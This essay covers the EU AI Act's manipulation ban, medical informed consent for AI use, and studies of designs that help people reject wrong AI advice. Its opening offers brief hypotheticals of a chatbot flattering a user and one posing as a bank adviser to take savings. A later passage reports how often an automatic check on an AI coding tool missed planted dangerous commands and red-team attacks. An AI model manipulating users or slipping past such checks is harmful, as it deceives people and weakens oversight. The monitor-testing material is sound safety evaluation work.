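Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. A system falls under the main ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.
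- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes such harm.

If a chatbot flatters a man into believing that he was right to stop speaking to his sister, it may well have changed his decision. But the company may not have made it flattering on purpose, and a court might not consider a family quarrel significant harm. A chatbot built to pose as a bank adviser and talk people out of their savings would be a much clearer case of unlawful manipulation. A notice that the adviser was an AI would not make the scheme lawful.

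### Whether a doctor must mention the AI

A doctor recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains the risks, but doesn't mention that she based her recommendation on an AI's analysis of the patient's records. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, uses this example to ask whether American law requires her to tell him. To win a claim over informed consent, a patient typically has to prove four things:

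1. The doctor failed to disclose a risk that she should have disclosed.
2. That risk materialised.
3. The patient, or a prudent person in his position, would have decided differently if he had known about it.
4. No exception applied, such as an emergency.

None of these concerns whether the patient understood what the doctor did disclose.

About half of American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and about half require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Cohen concludes that under either standard, doctors usually don't have to tell patients about AI. Doctors draw on lectures, journal articles and previous patients without listing them all, and an AI's recommendation can be seen as one more input.

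Doctors don't necessarily have to tell patients about an AI just because nobody can explain how it reached its answer. They recommend aspirin without mentioning that they don't know how it works. Cohen contrasts this with a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A patient would want to know about the toy because the doctor has no reason to think its answers are right. The argument for requiring doctors to mention an AI is therefore weaker if there is good evidence that it improves decisions.

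Cohen also looks for earlier cases that might support a duty to disclose:

| Earlier cases | When the use of AI would be most similar |
|---|---|
| A different surgeon operated from the one the patient had chosen | The doctor adopts the AI's recommendation automatically |
| A doctor had a financial interest in research on the patient's cells | The hospital uses the AI to cut costs, not to improve care |
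| A doctor misled a patient who asked about his experience | The doctor denies using AI when the patient asks |

Cohen thinks a claim would be more plausible in these situations but still far from certain. Most courts don't require doctors to volunteer that they are inexperienced, and some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

Even if a doctor had a duty to mention the AI, the patient would have to show that knowing about it would have changed the decision. In a national US survey cited in the study of consent documents described below, more than 80% of respondents said they should be notified whenever AI is used in their care. This suggests that the information matters to patients, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen a different treatment.

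Cohen also imagines a future in which every available doctor uses AI. Patients could refuse it only by going without care. He sees no problem with this if the AI improves care, because patients have no right to outdated tests either. That is a reasonable argument for using the AI, but it does not show that patients have freely chosen it.

### State disclosure laws

Some states have since created duties that Cohen could not find in the case law. Since September 2025, Texas has required healthcare practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this to their patients. In Texas, the doctor in Cohen's example would probably have to mention the AI.

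Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to contact a person. The label isn't needed if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. This exception relies on reviewers to catch errors, but even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial sometimes missed them.

### What research volunteers are told

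Medical research has stricter consent rules than ordinary care, so one might expect its consent documents to be better. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025 and found 114 AI trials with public consent documents. They recorded what each document disclosed and measured its length and reading difficulty.

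| Finding | Documents, of 114 |
|---|---|
| Did not disclose the type or use of AI | 66 (58%) |
| Mentioned no risks at all | 21 (18%) |
| Mentioned operational or technical risks | 3 (3%) |
| Were both short and readable | 16 (14%) |
| Did not explain what would happen to data after withdrawal | 51 (45%) |
| Let volunteers choose what would happen to that data | 4 (4%) |

The 58% figure doesn't separate information about the type of AI from information about its role, so it doesn't show how many documents left out the role. Few volunteers need to know whether a system is a "convolutional neural network", but most would want to know whether it will choose their treatment. Researchers had often disclosed the AI method to the registry, where only 30% of entries omitted it.

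More worryingly, only three documents mentioned technical risks, even though an AI's mistakes are an obvious risk of testing it. Some others may have covered the consequences of mistakes under clinical risks, which 21 documents mentioned.

Su and colleagues counted a document as short if it had fewer than 15,000 characters, about ten minutes' reading. They measured difficulty with the SMOG index, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

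SMOG score = 1.043 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.129

The cutoff was a score of 13, the start of college-level reading, which corresponds to about three words of three or more syllables per sentence. (The paper prints the formula without the square root, apparently by mistake.) A document can pass this test and still be confusing, because the index does not account for what the words mean.

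Every document guaranteed the right to withdraw from the trial, but in 29 of them the researchers said they would continue to use data they had already collected from volunteers who withdrew.

Su and colleagues suggest that riskier trials had documents that were harder to read, but the correlation was not statistically significant, and only three trials were high-risk. They also saw only the versions in the registry. Researchers may have given volunteers different documents or explained the AI in person, and nobody tested what the volunteers understood.

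### A clinic's notice

Suppose a clinic in Texas uses software that flags possible cancers on chest scans. Every patient signs a notice that reads, "We use artificial intelligence to help diagnose your condition. A physician makes every final decision." This notice is enough if the law requires only that the clinic disclose its use of AI.

Suppose the software catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have cancer. The software flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 healthy patients. So only 18 of the 67 flagged patients, or 27%, have cancer.

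Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation would cover what the system recommends, how confident it is, its main limitations and the alternatives. The clinic could turn these into questions for patients with flagged scans:

| Question | Correct answer | Is it in the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clinic use AI in your diagnosis? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the software recommend? | A second scan | No |
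| How likely is a flagged patient to have cancer? | About 27% | No |
| For whom is the software less accurate? | Patients under 40 | No |
| What else could you ask for? | A reading without the software, which takes a week longer | No |

A patient who reads the whole notice can learn only one of the five answers from it. The clinic has met its duty to disclose, but she would fail the comprehension test unless she already knew the other answers or someone explained them to her.

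More information could even mislead her. If the clinic added that the software "finds 90% of cancers", she might think she had a 90% chance of having cancer. It would be clearer to write that about 27 in every 100 people with a flagged scan have cancer. The clinic could test this wording on a few dozen patients and revise it until most of them could answer the questions. Staff could then use teach-back with patients facing a serious decision.

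### The case against disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosure usually fails. Their argument is that too many things have to go right:

1. Lawmakers must identify the information that people need.
2. Organisations must present it properly.
3. People must read it.
4. They must understand it.
5. They must use it to make a better decision.

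Even a notice with the right information will help only one person in eight if half the people read it, half of those understand it, and half of those use it. People also don't have time to read every notice, even if each takes only a few minutes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure laws appeal to lawmakers because they cost the government little, and that they can take the place of rules that would work better.

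An experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch shows how badly the third step can fail. They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of just over a minute on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed both this clause and one about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

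This was a planted-error test applied to a contract. The participants were students with little reason to worry about joining a social network, and patients about to have surgery might read more carefully. Skipping the terms can also be sensible, since reading them takes a long time and rarely changes anything. But that supports the critics, because it means people are unlikely to start reading such documents just because someone tells them to.

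Cohen accepts much of this criticism. He notes that most patients don't understand what they are told, even after well-designed efforts to inform them, and that many are reluctant to use the information they do understand.

### Shorter notices, tests and duties

Shortening notices, the simplest remedy, may not help. In 2016 Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton reported that simplified privacy notices made little or no difference to what people understood or were willing to reveal. A short notice can also leave out what matters, as the clinic's two sentences do.

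Testing comprehension deals with the fourth step directly. Ankolekar argues that the question should be whether patients can use an explanation, not whether they received one. But testing takes time, and it would be unfair to refuse treatment to people who fail. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. It makes more sense to treat a low score as evidence that the notice is inadequate than as a reason to turn the patient away.

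Su and colleagues propose a checklist for consent documents in AI trials, which includes limits on length and difficulty. The checklist requires researchers to test whether people understand at least one visual aid, but not whether they understand the document as a whole. Four experts reviewed the checklist, but Su and colleagues did not test whether it improves understanding.

Disclosure may also help even if patients don't understand it. Cohen suggests that it could influence the doctors and hospitals who have to make it. For example, a hospital that must publish how often its software is wrong may choose better software. This could work if journalists or regulators read the figures, but a notice as vague as the clinic's would give them nothing to use.

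The other approach is to impose duties that consent can't remove. The EDPB states that consent does not excuse an organisation from treating people fairly or allow it to collect data it doesn't need. The AI Act's ban on manipulation works in much the same way. Cohen asks why lawmakers would not directly require evidence that medical AI is reliable, if reliability is the aim. Such duties protect people who never read the terms, just as no court would enforce NameDrop's claim to a first-born child, however many users had agreed to it.

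But fixed duties work less well when people could reasonably make different choices. Cohen gives the example of a breast cancer tool trained on too few scans of Black women. Its recommendations may be less accurate for them than for white women but still better than the available alternative. Banning the tool could leave Black women worse off, and using it without telling them would deny them a choice about a risk that falls mainly on them. A doctor could let a patient make an informed choice by explaining the difference in accuracy and checking that she understood it.

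## Which designs help people accept the right answers

Suppose people using an AI tool accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After a stern warning is added, they accept 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Users now accept far fewer errors, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is still 40 percentage points, and d′ is still 1.28.

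A design succeeds if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A design that only makes people reject more of everything has failed, even if it suits a few tasks where errors do serious harm. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a case from the University of Texas in which people were 4.5 points more likely to override an AI when its explanations highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than others.

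### Explanations before chatbots

Explanations should help, since people can check the AI's reasons for flaws. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), using the LSAT questions described earlier and reviews of beer and books that participants classified as positive or negative. Each condition had about 100 participants. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

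On the beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84%, people who saw its answer and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted scored 88%. People did no better when a human expert chose the highlights. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

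The researchers also tried an adaptive design that gave arguments for the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought earlier experiments had failed because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In their five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, but in hard ones, people with explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer, and explanations that were easier to follow helped more. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

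Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help only if they let the person verify the answer. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but an explanation of why a tumour looks benign may not let a patient check the diagnosis.

### Explanations that LLMs write

An LLM can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), LLM explanations made people rely more on the AI without making them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer, and their times became less predictable.

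The best recent result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen (not the legal scholar in the previous section), Feng and colleagues (2026). They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
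|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The LLM's explanations improved both columns, so they pass the test. Only the group that saw them scored above the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and the other three groups would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer.

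The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. With LLM explanations, people corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a smaller study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

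The contrast fits Fok and Weld's argument. Readers can check a verbal argument against the LSAT passage it concerns, whereas a verbal description of a pattern of shapes is hard to compare with the picture. Cohen and colleagues did not directly test whether this explains the difference, and the LSAT result needs to be replicated because each group had only 20 people.

### Arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not verify the answers. They showed high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the LLM DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

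Some people saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces before its answer) or a summary of it. Others saw an explanation written after the answer, which argued either for the answer or both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
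| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right from wrong. The full trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers just as much, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4%. People with the trace accepted more right answers, while people with the two-sided explanation accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

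Two-sided explanations are therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, provided the result holds up. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

Asking users which explanation they prefer would not show which one helps them accept the right answers. Palod and colleagues found that people called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

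### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each AI recommendation and instead follow general rules they have formed about when to trust the AI. In 2021 the researchers tested three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, meant to interrupt this habit. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

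These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also reduced reliance on right advice. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people becoming more suspicious of the advice in general. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that decides which designs to keep by asking its customers could drop the most effective ones.

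A gentler form of cognitive forcing leaves part of the work to the user. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) gave 264 people a shortest-path puzzle and 210 people short texts to correct. Each task came with a suggested solution and a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with task difficulty and with how much people enjoy hard thinking.

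### A disclaimer, coloured words and a missing answer

To compare three designs for LLM advice, Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to one of the designs or to ordinary advice. Everyone answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right or wrong at random, and correct answers earned a small bonus.

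- **Disclaimer.** A sentence after the advice reminded people to verify it.
- **Highlighting.** Red and pink marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the LLM's.

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap |
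|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers reduced reliance on bad advice the most, but people also followed less of the good advice. The researchers combined the two effects by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio compared with ordinary advice (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence because the study made many such comparisons. The disclaimer brought no clear improvement in the jar task.

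It is also unclear how the disclaimer worked. Participants couldn't do what it recommended, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Each person saw the disclaimer at most four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a constant warning.

The implicit answer was the clearest example of how a design can fail. In the jar task, it reduced the share of people who followed good advice from 91% to 67%, and the share who followed bad advice from 85% to 57%. These figures count any move towards the advice as following it. People who saw the implicit answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as people who saw ordinary advice.

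Highlighting had a different weakness, because a low probability can mean that the model might have chosen another word, such as "roughly" for "about", even when the fact is not in doubt. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the highlights gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they decided correctly. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw it without highlights. But *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface that sets an LLM's claims beside the evidence for them, cites a laboratory study in which confidence highlighting helped users catch errors. The effect may depend more on what is highlighted than on whether highlights are used.

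### Links to sources

A source link lets people check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers with an explanation, with sources, with both and with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
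|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first gap is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible than the true ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a good design should do. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the reduction in accepted errors.

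Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When the LLM was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who chose to click may have differed from the others in ways that explain part of this gap. Even those who opened a source were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Invented or irrelevant sources could do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

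People also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. One LLM reply included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three replies contained a contradiction, so this result is promising but not firm. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could point out contradictions.

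### Confidence scores

A confidence score such as "85% sure" is quicker to use than a source, but whether it helps depends on how well it matches how often the AI is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that displayed its confidence. Well-calibrated scores raised people's accuracy by 20%. Miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2%, which could be due to chance, and people who saw them tended to accept wrong answers that carried high confidence and reject right ones that carried low confidence.

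Users can't be expected to notice when an AI's confidence scores are inaccurate. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The rate of misuse, or reliance on wrong advice, was 41% among everyone who worked with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% among people whose AI had accurate scores.

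Confidence scores need more than calibration to help people choose which answers to accept. An AI that displays 80% beside every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the answers more likely to be right from the rest. Lee and See call this missing property resolution. Differences in resolution may explain why results conflict. Probabilities did not help in the LSAT study by Cohen and colleagues, and Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

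The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues studied could supply such scores for LLMs. A developer would still have to check them on its own users' questions, and again after each model update.

### Teaching users, and what Microsoft learned

The evidence for training is weaker. Skitka's training reduced only one of the two kinds of error, and planted errors still misled some of the doctors in Pakistan after their course. Feedback after each answer looks more promising in Shaw and Nave's puzzle study, so people may learn more from practice on real mistakes than from a lecture about them. However, Shaw and Nave tested feedback only together with payment.

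Microsoft has tried to turn such findings into advice for its product teams. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, summarise the lessons, and Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* sets out three goals for designers:

- Give users a realistic picture of what the system can do and how it fails.
- Signal when they should verify an output.
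- Make verification easy.

The first goal includes teaching people that an LLM generates text rather than merely retrieving it, which Schwartz had misunderstood. For the second, the framework suggests highlighting, confirmation boxes and critiques written by the AI itself. The third fits the best-supported results here, from the maze studies and the research on source links. Passi and colleagues had similarly recommended making verification easier in 2024.

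Both Microsoft documents stress that these measures can backfire. The framework warns that the mere presence of sources can increase trust, and that users may find rare mistakes harder to detect than common ones. It gives no figures for how well each measure works, but advises teams to test their own product for accuracy, time and satisfaction. That is sensible, given how differently the same explanation worked on LSAT questions and visual puzzles. Satisfaction should count least of the three, though, because people often prefer the designs that mislead them.

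### Giving people fewer decisions

All these designs require people's attention, which is limited. The loan officer with 200 applications a day would not read the sources for every one. Another approach is to let software handle routine outputs and send people only the consequential or doubtful ones.

For their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have been achieved by a policy of accepting the AI's answer when the AI clearly favoured one option and keeping the person's answer otherwise.

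| | People who saw probabilities | Calculated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Corrected the AI when it was wrong | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Final accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The policy did better overall because it kept correct answers that people had rejected. But it also kept some wrong answers that people had corrected, because the AI had been confident about them. The researchers applied the policy only to answers they had already collected, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

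Anthropic's coding tool gives the strongest practical case. The automatic check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Anthropic reports that the check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and that the testers refused only six of those. Having people review everything the check passed would have caught about 5% of its misses. It would also have brought back the long series of prompts that people stop reading.

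Anthropic's tool returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Apollo Research, an outside firm, attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The main objection to screening is that it moves uninformed acceptance to the screening system instead of ending it. A programmer who used to approve commands without reading them now accepts whatever the screening system lets through, and she may know even less about how that system fails. The system may also make the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

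Hardwig's argument suggests an answer to the first part. A user's acceptance can be informed without her reading each command, as long as she knows how often the screening system misses dangerous ones in work like hers. This answers the objection only if someone measures that rate, and random sampling is slow. If two dangerous commands slip through among 10,000, a reviewer who reads a random 100 has only about a 2% chance of seeing either. Planting dangerous commands is much faster, and an independent tester should choose them.

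### A design for summarising a medical record

The following illustrative design combines these results for a single task. None of the experiments tested it as a whole.

Suppose a doctor admits a patient with pneumonia and has to choose an antibiotic. The patient's record is 80 pages long, and an LLM condenses it into 25 statements.

In one design, a doctor examines the patient and enters a provisional treatment before opening the AI's summary of the patient's record. She also lists the facts that would change her plan, such as an allergy, poor kidney function or a drug interaction. She can then test the summary against her plan, and researchers can compare her first answer with her final one.

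The screen shows each of the AI's statements beside the dated sentence in the patient's record that supports it. It shows the sentence itself rather than a link because many people never open links, and it adds no argument for the statement. If two entries conflict, such as a penicillin allergy in 2019 and "no known allergies" in 2023, the doctor sees both. Statements without a supporting sentence go into a separate list marked as unsupported. The screen displays confidence scores only if the hospital has found them accurate on its own records.

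The doctor checks the statements that bear on the facts she listed, perhaps six of the 25. If finding a passage in the record takes a minute but comparing one on the screen takes ten seconds, the six checks take one minute instead of at least six minutes. She can read the rest as background.

A doctor can't tell from the supporting sentences what the summary left out, and a missing allergy may be the most dangerous error. The software therefore copies allergies, current medicines and recent test results from the record's lists without using the LLM. It also uses an ordinary keyword search to find uncited passages about the facts the doctor listed.

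**The hospital measures** whether this works before any patient depends on it. It uses fictional records and plants errors in some of the summaries, including wrong doses and omissions. It randomly gives doctors the new design, a plain summary or only the full record, since a doctor who hurries through 80 pages will miss things too. For each group, it records:

- the share of right statements that doctors accept
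- the share of wrong statements that they accept
- the share of omissions that they notice
- whether they choose a safe treatment
- how long they take

A fall in accepted errors from 50% to 35% would be hard to attribute to chance with 60 doctors in each group and five wrong statements per doctor, but it could easily be chance with only ten doctors in each group. If doctors also accept far fewer of the right statements, the design has mostly made them distrust the summary, and the hospital should change the design. The hospital should repeat the test after six months of use, because by then the doctors will have seen hundreds of correct summaries and may have stopped reading the sentences beside them.
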